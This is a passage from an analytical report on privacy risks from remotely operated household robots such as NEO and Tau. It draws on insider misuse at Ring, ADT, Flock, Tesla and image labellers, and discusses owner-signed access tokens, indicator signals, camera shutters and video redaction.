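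404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room* describes a more recent case at Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that sells cameras and licence-plate readers to police and cities. Flock sales employees opened cameras in Dunwoody, Georgia, to demonstrate the technology to police departments elsewhere. Some of the cameras overlooked a pool and a children's gymnastics room at a Jewish community centre. Flock confirmed the access but said the city had authorised it, and denied that anyone was spying on children.

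A resident, Jason Hunyar, got the access logs through a public records request. In *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?*, he counted 185 views of live and recorded footage by one Flock executive since the start of 2025. He pointed out that the logs showed when an employee opened a live view but not when they closed it. An employee who opened the pool camera and logged no other action for three hours may have watched for all of that time or for ten seconds.

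Hunyar wanted the city to cancel its contract, and his logs do not prove that Flock's staff had an improper motive. The access appears to have been authorised, but the people on camera had no reason to expect it, especially as Flock's website said that nobody at the company was "accessing or monitoring your footage". Flock agreed to stop using Dunwoody's cameras in demonstrations and to train staff to choose more public places, such as retail car parks, and the city renewed its contract. Robot companies will also be tempted to use customers' cameras in demonstrations, because a robot folding laundry in a customer's home is more convincing than one in a showroom.

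### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, the person had standing access, meaning access that continued even when no task required it. A Ring engineer could open a stranger's bedroom camera at any time. Aviles needed access to a customer's account for a few minutes but kept it for years. Verkada's sales director needed the office cameras for demonstrations but could also use them at other times.

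The motive was usually sexual, and the offenders chose their targets by appearance or by labels such as room names. None of these cases involved theft. One exception to the sexual pattern was the Ring employee who helped a customer's ex-husband, a case closer to stalking.

A robot company that files its recordings by chore could unintentionally create similar labels, because "change the sheets" identifies a bedroom as reliably as "Master Bedroom" does. A company needs an index like this to train robots on particular chores, but a support agent investigating a broken wheel does not need to search it.

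Company rules did little to prevent misuse in any of these cases. Ring's handbook prohibited it, and Aviles broke ADT's policy thousands of times. The companies' own monitoring didn't catch anyone either. The person who raised the alarm was a colleague, a customer or, at Flock, a resident who had made a records request.

| Case | What staff viewed | How long it lasted | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
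| Ring, 2017 | Recordings | About three months | A colleague |
| Ring, January 2018 | Recordings | Unknown | An employee |
| Ring, 2018–19 (alleged) | Customers' videos, with copies taken | About 18 months | A whistleblower |
| ADT | Live feeds, and possibly recordings | Four and a half years | A customer |
| Florida (alleged) | Live feeds and recordings | Days | The customer |
| Verkada | Images captured from office cameras | Reported after six months | Someone who told human resources |
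| Flock (authorised, according to the company) | Live feeds and recordings | Since at least 2025 | A resident |

These findings count against Børnich's argument that monitoring makes NEO safer than a human cleaner. Ring could look up at least some of what its employee viewed, but he still continued until a colleague happened to notice. Even then, her supervisor thought his behaviour looked like ordinary engineering work. A robot operator who looks around a bedroom will appear even more to be doing normal work if the customer has asked for the bed to be made.

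Other features of the cases are less worrying for robot owners. The Ring employee could browse thousands of cameras for a target, but an operator who can connect only to an assigned robot cannot choose which home to see. People also forget about a camera on a shelf, whereas they are likely to notice a robot that comes for an hour to clean, and can dress accordingly. A NEO that stays in the house is easier to forget, as a camera is.

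The Ring employee is therefore most like someone with access to a robot company's stored footage, such as an engineer or a support agent. Aviles is most like a technician or an installer. None of the offenders closely resembles a robot operator, because watching the home was not the main part of their jobs. These cases are good evidence for restricting access to stored footage and customers' accounts, but the case for restricting operators relies more on analogy.

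### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Dividing the number of known offenders by the number of staff with access may not give a reliable rate of misuse. The FTC said Ring gave "thousands" of employees and contractors access to customers' videos, and its complaint lists five incidents. If 2,000 people had access and a different person was behind each incident, the known offenders would make up 0.25% of them.

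That figure would be close to meaningless, because it counts only those who were caught. There were about 10 offenders in all if Ring discovered half of them, but about 100, or 5% of the staff in this example, if it discovered one in twenty. Ring did not have the monitoring needed to tell which estimate is closer. The cases therefore cannot confirm or rule out the 1% a year used earlier to illustrate the risk from a growing workforce.

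The known cases may also differ from the undiscovered ones. Someone who watches for an hour a day is more likely to attract a colleague's attention than someone who looks once, and an employee who tells a burglar when a house is empty may never come under suspicion. The lack of theft in these cases is therefore only weak evidence that staff do not use their access for theft.

There is also a bias toward overstating misuse. The FTC took Ring to court because its controls were unusually poor, and ADT has since closed, or said it would close, the route Aviles used. A company that limited staff access from the start might have far fewer offenders.

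Recent events in Georgia show how much the number of known cases depends on whether anyone looks for them. Police there use Flock's license plate readers to look up where a car has been. In 2026 Flock introduced a tool that alerts a department to unusual searches by its own staff, and allegations multiplied. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (2026) described cases at seven agencies in which 21 people had been suspended, dismissed or charged. One former officer faced charges over searches from 2024 and 2025 that had previously gone unpunished.

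These cases involved police employees searching for cars rather than company staff looking into homes, and many of the allegations are unproven. But the employees had valid accounts, and experts interviewed for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What to know about Flock Safety* (2026) said the most common pattern was an officer tracking someone they knew personally. The Institute for Justice, a civil-rights law firm, had identified at least 20 cases of romantic stalking across the United States, and one of its lawyers said these were only a small part of the total.

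The same article reported that Atlanta's police audited 115,578 searches from 2026 and flagged about 79, or 0.07%, for further review. That share could overstate misuse, since some of the flagged searches may have been legitimate. It could also understate it, since Flock's tool looks for departures from an agency's normal use. An officer whose improper searches resemble everyone else's could escape detection, much as the Ring employee at first escaped his colleague's report.

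A rate per search is also a poor measure of how many people are responsible, because a single offender can account for most of the searches. Anywhere from one to 79 officers could have made the 79 searches. Aviles alone opened customers' accounts more than 9,600 times.

After uncovering misuse, the sheriff of Hall County, north-east of Atlanta, said his office would cut the number of people who could use Flock from 124 to 24 and keep the data for seven days instead of 30. If the office can work with 24 users, about four-fifths of its staff accounts had been creating risk for little benefit.

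A robot company could estimate its own rate of misuse by reviewing randomly chosen sessions. If reviewers checked 1,000 sessions and found no misuse, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of finding none is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 5%. At Tau's target of 1,000 cleanings a week, that could still mean up to three abused sessions every week. The review would also miss any misuse that reviewers could not recognise.

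## How recorded images leak through labelling and internal sharing

Data labellers receive private footage as part of their job, whereas the Ring employee had to search for it. They may also work for another company in another country. In the best-documented case involving a household robot, pictures of the people who tested it ended up on Facebook.

### From a bathroom floor to a chat group

In 2020 the American company iRobot was developing its J7 series of Roomba robot vacuum cleaners, which use a front-facing camera to recognise obstacles such as shoes and pet waste. It needed pictures of real homes, so it put test robots in the homes of employees and recruited testers. These robots had recording hardware and software that the retail models lack. The leaked images were stored ones, and nobody was watching live or steering the robots.

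Eileen Guo, who investigated the leak for *MIT Technology Review*, said in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that the robots sent the images to iRobot's servers and that iRobot passed them to labelling companies. One was Scale AI, a San Francisco start-up that hires contractors around the world. Security Intelligence reported that it received more than two million images. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) reported that gig workers in Venezuela who were labelling the objects in each room then posted screenshots in private groups on Facebook and the chat app Discord.

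At least 15 of these images reached Guo's magazine. One showed a woman sitting on a toilet, and another the face of a boy of about eight or nine. Guo told Marketplace that the workers meant no harm and wanted help with strange shapes in homes very different from Venezuelan ones. That explanation is plausible for a picture of an unfamiliar appliance, but less so for the toilet picture, because that screenshot included an instruction not to tag the image, which was there only for context.

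iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI in autumn 2022, shortly after *MIT Technology Review* asked about the images, which were by then about two years old. It confirmed that its robots had taken them and said it had notified the people they showed. Fifteen images out of two million would be about one in 130,000, but that counts only the screenshots that somebody gave to a journalist.

### What the testers thought they had agreed to

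iRobot's defence was consent. Colin Angle, then its chief executive, wrote that the images came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed agreements, and the company pointed out that each test robot carried a sticker warning of video recording. Nearly a dozen people who had taken part between 2019 and 2022 then came forward to dispute this, according to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023).

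Half a dozen testers supplied copies of iRobot's general test agreement, which let the company use their images for "internal training, including machine learning and object detection". The agreement did not mention that people would look at the images, and a tester could easily have taken "internal" to mean that the images would stay at iRobot. A spokesman replied that the company had separate terms for tests that involved labelling, but iRobot cited legal reasons for not giving the magazine the agreements for the 15 leaked images.

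Some of these testers knew the technology well. Greg, a software engineer who had tested more than 50 products, expected people to review only the images the software could not handle. Igor, who works in IT for a bank, thought iRobot had disclosed the recording responsibly but objected to "the overall storage and control that allowed a contractor to export the data". His complaint is the hardest for iRobot to answer because better wording in the agreement would not have resolved it.

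The agreements also relied on one person to consent for everyone in the home. iRobot encouraged testers to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the rooms where the robot was working. But testers ran the vacuum several times a week for weeks or months, and few families could keep a child out of those rooms every time.

### Tesla's labellers and their private chats

An obvious response to the Roomba leak is to stop using outside labellers, as the carmaker Tesla had already done. Tesla's cars record their surroundings to help train its self-driving software, and by 2016 about 400 workers at Samasource, an outsourcing organisation with an office in Nairobi, were labelling the images. Tesla grew dissatisfied with the quality of their work and hired its own labellers, more than 1,000 of them by 2021.

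Nine former Tesla employees told Reuters that groups of workers shared customers' recordings on the company's internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022 (*Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars*, The National, 2023). One clip showed a naked man walking up to a car, and another showed a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Staff also shared pictures of distinctive things in people's garages, including a submersible sports car from a James Bond film that belonged to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive.

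The motive was mostly entertainment. One former labeller said sharing helped "break the monotony", and another said that colleagues who were promoted had often become known for posting funny images. Managers sometimes cracked down on the public channels, but sharing continued in private chats.

Tesla assured customers that recordings were anonymous, but seven former employees said their software could show where a recording was made, which might reveal the owner's address. A household robot's footage could carry the same risk if the file includes a map location or a booking number, even without a name.

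Tesla had a legitimate reason to label the garage videos, because its cars had trouble backing out of garages. It assigned some labellers to mark up footage from inside them. Engineers need the most data on the tasks that their machines do worst. If a household robot struggles to change sheets or scrub a bath, its engineers will need more footage of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Reuters approached more than 300 former Tesla employees, and little more than a dozen answered questions, all anonymously. Some had seen colleagues share images only for work. Reuters could not establish how widespread sharing for other reasons was, but nine people described it, which is good evidence that it happened. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. A Tesla owner filed a proposed class action the day after Reuters published (Mollman, 2023, *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy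 violations*). US senators Markey and Blumenthal wrote to Tesla asking why its policies and technical measures had failed and whether its executives had known.

### Meta's glasses, where viewing was the job

Samasource, now called Sama, later labelled images from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, published an investigation of this work based on interviews with more than 30 Sama employees, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Workers said they had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank cards caught on camera by accident. One described a man who put his glasses on a bedside table before his wife came in and undressed, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses say they see users’ most intimate* (2026).

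Some of these recordings were probably accidental. UploadVR explained that the glasses can wrongly detect the phrase "Hey Meta" and capture an image the wearer didn't ask for. A household robot that films an entire visit can record somebody coming out of the shower without any such error.

None of these accounts describes a Sama worker leaking a clip. The workers had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Sama banned phones and had cameras in the office, according to The Decoder. Those measures may well have kept the images inside the building, but they didn't protect the privacy of the woman in the bedroom, whom a stranger saw as a routine part of the job.

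Accounts differ on whether Meta hid people's faces before workers reviewed the footage. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* reported that nobody anonymised it, while The Decoder described face blurring that sometimes failed. The Decoder's account is more likely because it fits both the workers' descriptions and Meta's statement that it filters the data to help remove identifying information.

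American customers sued Meta in March, alleging that it had advertised its glasses as private while sending recordings to contractors. On 31 August their lawyers widened the case to include bystanders the glasses had recorded (Hong, 2026, *'Feeding the beast'*). Meta disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared, and Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, but Sama said nobody had told it of any failure. A co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement alleged that Meta was retaliating against workers for speaking out. Whatever Meta's reason, labellers elsewhere may conclude that speaking out is dangerous. One Sama worker had already said "If you start asking questions, you are gone", in NDTV's *Using Meta AI Glasses?*.

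Strict confidentiality can keep labellers from reporting misuse. In the home-camera cases, a colleague or a customer usually exposed the misuse, and customers cannot see what happens in a labelling office. A robot company that requires confidentiality from its labellers should therefore explicitly exempt reports of misuse and give labellers somewhere outside their own management to send them.

### Why the contracts failed

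iRobot promised testers that it would vet its suppliers and bind them to "strict confidentiality". It said that the workers who posted the images broke a written non-disclosure agreement between iRobot and Scale AI. But the agreement depended on the compliance of gig workers in Venezuela, whom iRobot did not employ and could not supervise. Guo thought the system was insecure for this reason.

A contract also prevents leaks mainly through the threat of punishment, which works only if someone discovers the leak. iRobot could stop working with Scale AI after a journalist contacted it, but it could not retrieve a screenshot already shared in a chat group. Tesla employed its labellers directly and could have dismissed any of them, but that threat was a weak deterrent in an office where, by one account, the people who shared the most images got promoted.

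The Venezuelan workers may also have had a practical reason to break the rules. A labeller who cannot identify an object has to guess, skip it or ask someone. If the official tools offer no quick way to ask, a chat group of other labellers is the natural place to do it. A button in the labelling software that sent questions to someone already cleared to see the image would have cost little and removed the best excuse for posting it elsewhere.

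### What would have reduced the exposure

The most effective measure is to delete pictures of people before they leave the robot, because nobody can leak an image they never receive. iRobot says its retail J-series robots immediately delete any image in which they detect a person. If the test robots had done the same, and had detected the woman and the boy, no labeller would have seen either of them. Deleting the woman's picture would have made little difference to the project, since nobody was supposed to label it.

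Some machines need to learn from images of people. Uber, which collects road footage for driverless cars, leaves faces unblurred because eye contact or a quick turn of the head can show that a pedestrian is about to cross. A humanoid may need similar cues to learn to hand somebody a cup, but it does not need them to learn to wipe a counter or fold a towel. A company could therefore delete people from most of its footage and keep them only for the tasks that depend on them.

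View-only tools, which display an image without letting the labeller download it, are a weaker safeguard. They make it harder to copy many files at once, but a worker at home can still photograph the screen. Sama's ban on phones prevents this, but it requires a supervised office, which companies avoid paying for when they use gig workers.

Companies can also send out fewer images. A humanoid could produce two million quickly. If each Tau robot kept one picture a second from each of its three cameras, an hour's visit would yield 10,800 images, and the couple of hundred cleanings that Tau had completed by November would yield about 2.2 million. Tau records video, so the true number of frames is far higher. Engineers could select only the few seconds in which a robot drops a plate, for example. They could also strip out the location and booking details and divide each household's clips among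 several labellers so that no labeller could follow a family through its day.

Labelling in-house did not stop Tesla's staff from sharing clips, though it may have limited how far they spread. Former employees said they had kept no copies, and Reuters could not obtain any, whereas the Roomba pictures reached Facebook. The comparison covers only two companies, and clips may have left Tesla without Reuters finding them. Most people would object even to a few dozen employees seeing their pictures, but it still matters to customers whether the whole internet can see them.

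### How Tau handles its recordings

Tau has ruled out the strongest of these measures, because it trains its models on unblurred footage and, according to KTVU, does not let customers opt out of recording. The Gadgeteer reported that Tau limits its outside labelling vendor to view-only access. This is better than letting the vendor keep files, but how much better depends on where the labellers work and whether they have phones beside them.

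Outside labellers and storage contractors also have access to Tau's footage, so owning the equipment does not give Tau the "full control" over its data that Koch claimed to CBS News. iRobot also owned its robots and servers, but it lost control of the images after it passed them on.

Tau keeps footage until a customer requests deletion. It also uses the video to compile a service record of what the robot cleaned, how long each job took and what went wrong, and keeps that record for seven years. If Tau has already used the footage for training when the customer requests deletion, it says it will not use the footage again, but the trained model stays as it is. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers slightly in response to each example, and the effects of thousands of visits overlap in the same numbers, so engineers have no simple way to remove the effect of one home's footage.

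This limitation adds little to the risk of leaks when a model only turns camera images into movements, because such a model has no stored photograph of the customer. Models that generate video, like the one 1X uses to plan NEO's movements, carry somewhat more risk, because image generators have occasionally reproduced pictures from their training data. The recorded files are a greater danger because people can open and copy them. A Tau customer should therefore ask for deletion as soon as the visit ends, since a later request will not remove a screenshot that a labeller has already taken.

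## Owner approval, scheduling and visible signals

An owner can refuse to let anyone connect to the robot, but can do little about a recording once a labeller has seen it. Børnich's case for NEO assumes that no employee looks through the robot's cameras until its owner agrees. A refusal protects the household only if something stops employees from connecting anyway, and critics doubt that the owner's decision binds the company's own staff.

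### What the customer does

NEO's owner schedules a session in the app and lists chores for the Expert, Road to VR reported. At the scheduled time, the owner must still let the Expert in with a spoken command or on the phone, according to SMARTmania, and AiNews reported that 1X requires this active consent for every connection. The rings on the robot's ears then turn from white to blue, according to Boing Boing, and the owner can end the session at any point.

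Fortune (2025) reported that an owner who wants NEO to vacuum or clean the bathroom will have to let a 1X employee use its body and cameras. An owner who always refuses prevents this access but has paid $20,000 for a robot that can do only basic tasks.

Tau's customers approve the operator's access once, when they book. The operator watches the whole visit, so there is no separate step where customers let the operator in. Tau relies instead on people in the room. An adult must stay for the full hour, and anyone present can stop the robot. The microphones are off, so the operator cannot hear someone shout "stop". Before the cleaning starts, customers should therefore ask the delivery crew how to halt the robot.

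Tau also takes its robot away afterwards, so an operator who later becomes curious about a customer no longer has a camera in the home. A NEO stays in the home, so if its owner books one hour of help a week, 1X has to prevent its staff from accessing the robot during the other 167 hours.

### One booking, three places to check it

Suppose a NEO owner books an Expert for Tuesday from 10:00 to 10:45 to fold laundry. The Expert does the job and disconnects. At 21:00 the same Expert, who noticed the owner that morning, tries to connect again. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on where the company checks for approval.

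The simplest check is a written rule. The staff handbook allows Experts to connect only during approved bookings, but the software at the operator's station lets them connect to any robot at any time. If an Expert connects at 21:00 without an approved booking, the company might discipline them later, if somebody notices. Ring had such a rule, and an employee still watched women's recordings for about three months.

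A check on the company's server is stronger. When the owner approves the session, the app notifies the server, which stores the robot's number, the Expert's number and the permitted period. The operator's station must request a connection from the server, which compares the request with the stored booking. A request at 21:00 doesn't match the booking, so the server refuses it.

That stops the Expert, but not an administrator who can change the server's records. The administrator could extend Tuesday's booking to 22:00, invent another one, or use a maintenance tool that skips the comparison. The robot would accept the connection because it cannot independently check what the owner approved. A Reddit user quoted by TechRadar imagined police with a warrant making 1X connect an operator to a NEO while its owner was out shopping, which the user said would be illegal but technically possible. With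 a server check, the company could do this without the owner's help.

The third option is to put the check on the robot. During setup, the owner's phone creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it gives to the robot. When the owner approves Tuesday's session, the phone uses the private key to sign a token, a short message that names the robot, the operator's station, the start time and the expiry time. The robot uses the public key to verify the signature. Until it has a valid token, it sends no video and accepts no command.

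The token can travel through the company's server because any change to it makes the signature invalid. At 21:00 the administrator can still write a false booking on the server but cannot sign a token for it. Reusing the morning's token also fails because it has expired. The robot should also keep a list of used tokens in case someone sets its clock back.

Short tokens make it easier to end a session. If each lasted five minutes, the phone could automatically sign a new one as the last expired, nine in all for the 45-minute booking. Once the owner tapped "stop", the phone would sign no more, and the operator would lose access within five minutes even if the server failed to pass on the instruction. A stop button on the robot would work immediately. But a flat phone battery would also end the session, perhaps while the robot was holding a glass, so the robot would need to be able to put things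 down safely by itself.

Voice approval works poorly with this design. A spoken "yes" carries no signature, and anyone in the room could say it. If the company's server interprets the speech, the robot must again rely on the server's report that the owner agreed. An owner who wants protection from the company's staff should approve sessions on their phone, if the robot allows that choice.

### The trust that remains

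Even if the robot checks signatures itself, the owner has to trust the people who write its software. In 1X's launch announcement, Jang and colleagues promise that NEO will gain abilities "with every software update". An employee who can release an update could remove the signature check or add an exception for one household. The company also writes the phone app, and a malicious version could sign tokens without asking the owner.

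Insiders could also get access through the process for replacing a lost phone. A support agent who can register an owner's new phone from the office could register their own phone instead. Aviles, the ADT technician, did something similar when he added his email address to customers' accounts. The robot could require someone to press a button on its body before it accepts a new phone, which would stop an agent in the office but not a technician visiting the home.

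The check also has to cover every way video can leave the robot. NEO sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers while it works autonomously. If that data includes images, an employee with access to those servers might see into the home without starting a session, even if 1X keeps its promise not to store the data.

These attacks are harder than editing a booking. A company can require several people to review an update, and a modified program leaves evidence that an investigator can find. A check on the robot would therefore be a large improvement for an owner mainly worried about a curious employee, but it would not stop an Expert from reading letters on the kitchen table during a session the owner approved.

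### What 1X and Tau disclose

According to AiNews, 1X says its Experts cannot access a NEO without permission. The Jerusalem Post reported that the company lets homeowners block any control they have not approved. Both statements would be true whether permission is checked on a server or on the robot, and the launch announcement says only that owners can schedule an Expert. A server check is more likely because booking services are usually built that way, but 1X has not confirmed this in these statements.

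Someone who paid the $200 deposit at launch had an advertised promise about access, but no contract term guaranteed it. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) from the launch covers visitors to its website, including their payment details, cookies and job applications, but does not mention the robot's cameras, remote sessions or which staff can connect. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), also from the launch, describe the product information on the site as "a general illustration" and not a warranty, and leave the detailed conditions to Terms of Sale that customers see when they are invited to buy.

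Tau is more open about its methods. At least one is a written rule, the customer's list of excluded areas, which Tau relies on its operators to obey, according to KTVU. The Gadgeteer reported that Tau keeps the live feed inside its own building, which limits where an operator can sit but does not make the feed depend on the customer's approval. This matters less for Tau because its robot is in the home for only an hour, with an adult watching.

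Buyers of a household robot could ask the company what would stop an engineer with full rights on the server from opening the camera. Requiring approval from the owner's phone is a much stronger safeguard than a company policy or a check on the company's server.

### Whether anyone notices a light

NEO's coloured rings are supposed to tell people at home that a person has connected. Research on laptops suggests that many will miss the change. Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Somebody's Watching Me?*, tested whether people noticed the small light that comes on beside a recording webcam. On average, 45% noticed it while working on the computer, but only 5% did while working on paper in front of it.

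The researchers then added symbols on the screen, and the share of people who noticed the signal rose to 93% during computer tasks and 59% during other tasks. The symbols probably helped because they appeared where people were already looking. Even so, about two in five people who were not using the computer missed the signal.

A humanoid is harder to overlook than a webcam light, but NEO also moves around when it works autonomously, so people have to look at the colour of its ear rings to tell whether a person is in control. Someone chopping onions with their back to the robot is in much the same position as the participants who were working on paper. According to 1X's product page, the rings also show the battery level and whether the robot is paying attention, so a visitor who notices a change may not know what it means.

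A camera can also be on while its warning light stays dark, as Brocker and Checkoway (2014) showed for a MacBook in *iSeeYou*. Because NEO's rings display several kinds of status, software almost certainly controls their colour. An employee who could alter that software might be able to connect while the rings stayed white.

On a household robot, a light that shows when a person is watching through the camera would be more useful than one that shows when the camera is on. Engineers can wire a light directly to a camera's power supply so that the camera cannot run without it, but the robot's camera has to be on whenever the robot walks, so this light would shine all day, whether or not anyone was watching. Instead, the component that checks the owner's token could also switch on the light, and the robot could release video to an operator only when the light was on.

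### Sounds, phones and shutters

A sound reaches people who are facing the other way or are in the next room. The robot could announce that a person from the company has connected, which a guest would understand without learning a colour code. But a guest who arrives ten minutes later will miss the announcement, and the family may turn it off if it wakes the baby. A phone message can reach an owner who is out, but not a visitor without the app.

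An opaque shutter is the hardest signal to fake. *PrivacEye* (2018) describes a head-worn camera with an eyelid-like shutter that is open when the camera is active and closed when it is not. The paper argues that bystanders could understand the shutter without an explanation, and that a closed shutter, unlike a light, cannot give a false reading.

| Signal | Who is likely to notice | Could altered software make it misleading? |
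|---|---|---|
| Light on the robot | Someone facing it who knows the colours | Yes, unless hardware controls it |
| Spoken announcement | Anyone awake and within earshot | Yes, by staying silent |
| Message on a phone | Residents with the app, at home or away | Yes, unless the phone must sign each session |
| Closed shutter | Anyone who can see the lens | No, because it blocks the view |

Do, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* why people trust lens covers more than indicator lights. Many users regard a device's manufacturer as "honest but curious", meaning that it obeys the law but has strong reasons to collect their data. Users can see for themselves that tape over a lens blocks the view, and nobody can remove the tape remotely.

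In the survey for *Smart Webcam Cover*, 61.5% of 200 users said they occasionally forgot to replace the cover after using their webcam. Do, Park and colleagues (2021) therefore designed a thin film that covers the lens by default. The user uncovers the lens by hand, and the film covers it again automatically when the webcam is not in use. They evaluated the idea by showing a video of the prototype to 20 people who already covered their webcams, so the study is better evidence about trust than about how the film would work in daily life.

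Camera covers would work best on a household robot between jobs. NEO could close its shutters while it charges, and a person in the room could easily see that they were closed. The shutters have to open when it starts to vacuum, and the person can then no longer tell from them whether software or a stranger is using the picture. Tau's robots would need a cover on each wrist as well as on the head. Camera covers also wouldn't stop NEO's four microphones from picking up sound.

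### What 15 households asked for

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It’s like a pet… but my pet doesn’t collect data about me*, asked 36 people from 15 American households, aged 3 to 67, to design the controls. In the summer of 2025, each household spent 90 minutes to two hours with a wheeled robot called Temi in a laboratory furnished like a living room. Participants marked on their own floor plans where the robot could go, discussed at least two privacy scenarios, and suggested features to address them. A researcher in the room controlled the robot and acted out some of their ideas.

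Almost every household wanted to limit where or when the robot could operate. Some proposed fixed routes or "active" hours, and others wanted it to enter a room only when nobody was home. Several participants found simple schedules too crude, because whether they minded the robot depended on what it was doing. One man said arranging his life around the robot's timetable would make him feel "held hostage" in his own home.

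Most participants also wanted personal profiles, so that one resident could not open another's conversations or recordings. Profiles create their own privacy risk, because the robot might have to recognise faces, voices or fingerprints to know whose profile to use. Some people accepted one of these methods but not another. If the company stores face templates, its staff have a new kind of data they could misuse. Storing the templates only on the robot would reduce that risk.

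The households disagreed about signals. Some wanted a discreet symbol, while others preferred to be interrupted, for example by a robot asking permission aloud before it enters a room. A few said that feeling slightly uncomfortable helped them remember that the robot could see them. But almost all the households wanted physical controls, such as an off button, a lens cover or removable storage. Several participants said they did not really believe a smart speaker had stopped listening until they unplugged it.

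These findings support a physical stop button and a lens cover more strongly than another app setting. The evidence is limited because the participants were mostly white and well educated, met the robot only once, and had to guess how they would feel after months with it at home. They also knew that the person driving it was a researcher in the same room, so the study did not test how people respond to a stranger watching from elsewhere. It shows what people want but not whether their designs would stop an insider.

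### People who never agreed

People who did not approve a NEO session may still be on camera during it. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that the robot captures images of everyone in the household, including children. A toddler cannot consent to this, and a babysitter may not know that the parents booked an Expert.

Guests have even less control. About half of the households in the study by Li and colleagues wanted to restrict how visitors used the robot, and several suggested a "guest mode". The researchers recommend that this mode stop visitors from seeing residents' data or giving the robot tasks without permission. This mainly protects the household. To protect guests as well, the mode should also postpone remote sessions until they leave, or at least ask them first. One couple in the study planned to explain to visitors what the robot could do and let them decide whether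 to bring it out.

Misuse by a partner is a more serious problem. One participant wondered how she would know whether another resident had left the robot recording so they could later watch what she had done that day. Having the robot check for a valid token would not help her, since a controlling partner's phone would produce one. The robot could instead notify every adult resident whenever anyone, including the account holder, connects. Some participants asked to be notified when another user opens the camera.

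Children may also want protection from their parents. When one mother suggested sending the robot to her children's rooms to check on them, her 11-year-old daughter said she would tell it to turn off. The mother then imagined the two of them repeatedly switching it on and off. Six of the eight families with children under 18 discussed parental controls, and they generally wanted tighter limits for young children than for teenagers.

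It is reasonable to let only an authorised adult start a remote session but let anyone stop it. A teenager might use this to annoy a parent, but the worst result is an unfinished chore. At Tau, a guest might be reluctant to object because doing so could cost the host $30. 1X describes ending a session as something the owner does, but it should let everyone in the room do so, ideally with a button on the robot, because a guest will not have the owner's app.

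### When approval becomes a habit

A family that uses an Expert twice a week would approve about 100 sessions a year, nearly all of them legitimate. After a few months, the owner may tap "yes" without reading the request. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues was already tired of the idea after a single session: "You shouldn't need to tell [the robot] over and over again". Another household thought they would eventually stop noticing whether the robot was capturing private moments, and a mother expected her children to "start ignoring it".

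Owners who go out cannot see the robot's lights. TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today to do all* notes that 1X tells users to remain attentive while NEO is operating, although its launch video shows them leaving home while the robot cleans. Owners who are out can still view the robot's camera feed in the app. An Expert who knows that the owner might be watching has a reason to behave, but few people who pay for help with the laundry will spend the hour supervising it.

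An owner's habit of approving requests matters most when the technical protection is strong. If the robot accepts only tokens signed by the owner's phone, the easiest way in for a dishonest employee is to ask the owner for approval. A tired owner might agree to a request at 21:00 for ten more minutes to finish the laundry. The app should therefore let only the owner start a booking, and never show a request that began with the company's staff. It could let the owner approve a familiar weekly session with one tap, but require a typed reason when the time, room or operator is new.

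## Hiding people and private rooms from the operator

Once an owner has approved a session, the operator can normally see everything in front of the robot's cameras, most of which has nothing to do with the job. Someone using a robot to fold towels needs to see the towels, the robot's hands and the edge of the table, but doesn't need to read the letter beside the towels or recognise the person on the sofa. A company can use software to blur or cover parts of the video before the operator sees it, which is called redaction. It can also bar the robot from some rooms.

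The objection to redaction is that an operator who sees less will do the job worse, and might break something or hurt someone. In 2015, two groups of American researchers tested how much a remote operator needs to see. Their results support redaction, although neither group tested a job as hard as changing a bed.

### Ways to alter the picture

The simplest method is a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A wider blur hides larger details. Butler and colleagues set the width to 5 pixels, about the smallest value that made most of the text in their pictures illegible. A fixed setting would not suit a moving robot, because print looks four times as tall from half a metre away as from two metres. The software would have to strengthen the blur as the robot approached the text.

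Superpixels hide small print but keep outlines, such as the edge of a table, sharp. The software groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches and fills each patch with its average colour. Butler and colleagues also made a version that shifts every hue to its opposite, turning red into cyan, because people can recognise a familiar brand by its colour.

| Method | What the operator sees | Main weakness |
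|---|---|---|
| Blur | A smeared version of the object | Large print and familiar shapes can survive |
| Blackout | A black patch | The patch reveals that something is hidden |
| Inpainting | Invented background where the object was | The robot may hit something the operator cannot see |
| Superpixels | Flat patches of colour with clear outlines | Recognisable shapes survive |
| Edge drawing | Outlines without colour or shading | Large lettering has outlines too |
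| Bounding boxes | A plain box in place of each object | The operator cannot see where to grip |

The right method depends on what the household wants to hide. *Video Manipulation Techniques for the Protection of Privacy in Remote Presence Systems* (Hubers, Andrulis and colleagues, 2015) describes three aims. Under "can't tell", the operator does not know that an object is there. Under "can't observe", they may know that something is there but not what it is. Under "can't discern", they can see that an object is a letter, for example, but cannot read it.

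Hiding a person's presence from the operator would be dangerous. An operator who didn't know a child was sitting on the floor might walk the robot into her. The robot's own software may stop it in time, but the operator is a useful second check. A solid silhouette would show where the child is while hiding her face and body.

### What viewers worked out anyway

Hubers and colleagues first tested these methods on 140 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. A small wheeled robot had filmed three scenes in a staged office, and the researchers edited the clips afterwards. Each participant watched one clip of each scene, either unaltered or with objects blurred, blacked out, inpainted or "abstracted" (smoothed to remove detail but keep strong edges, similar to superpixels).

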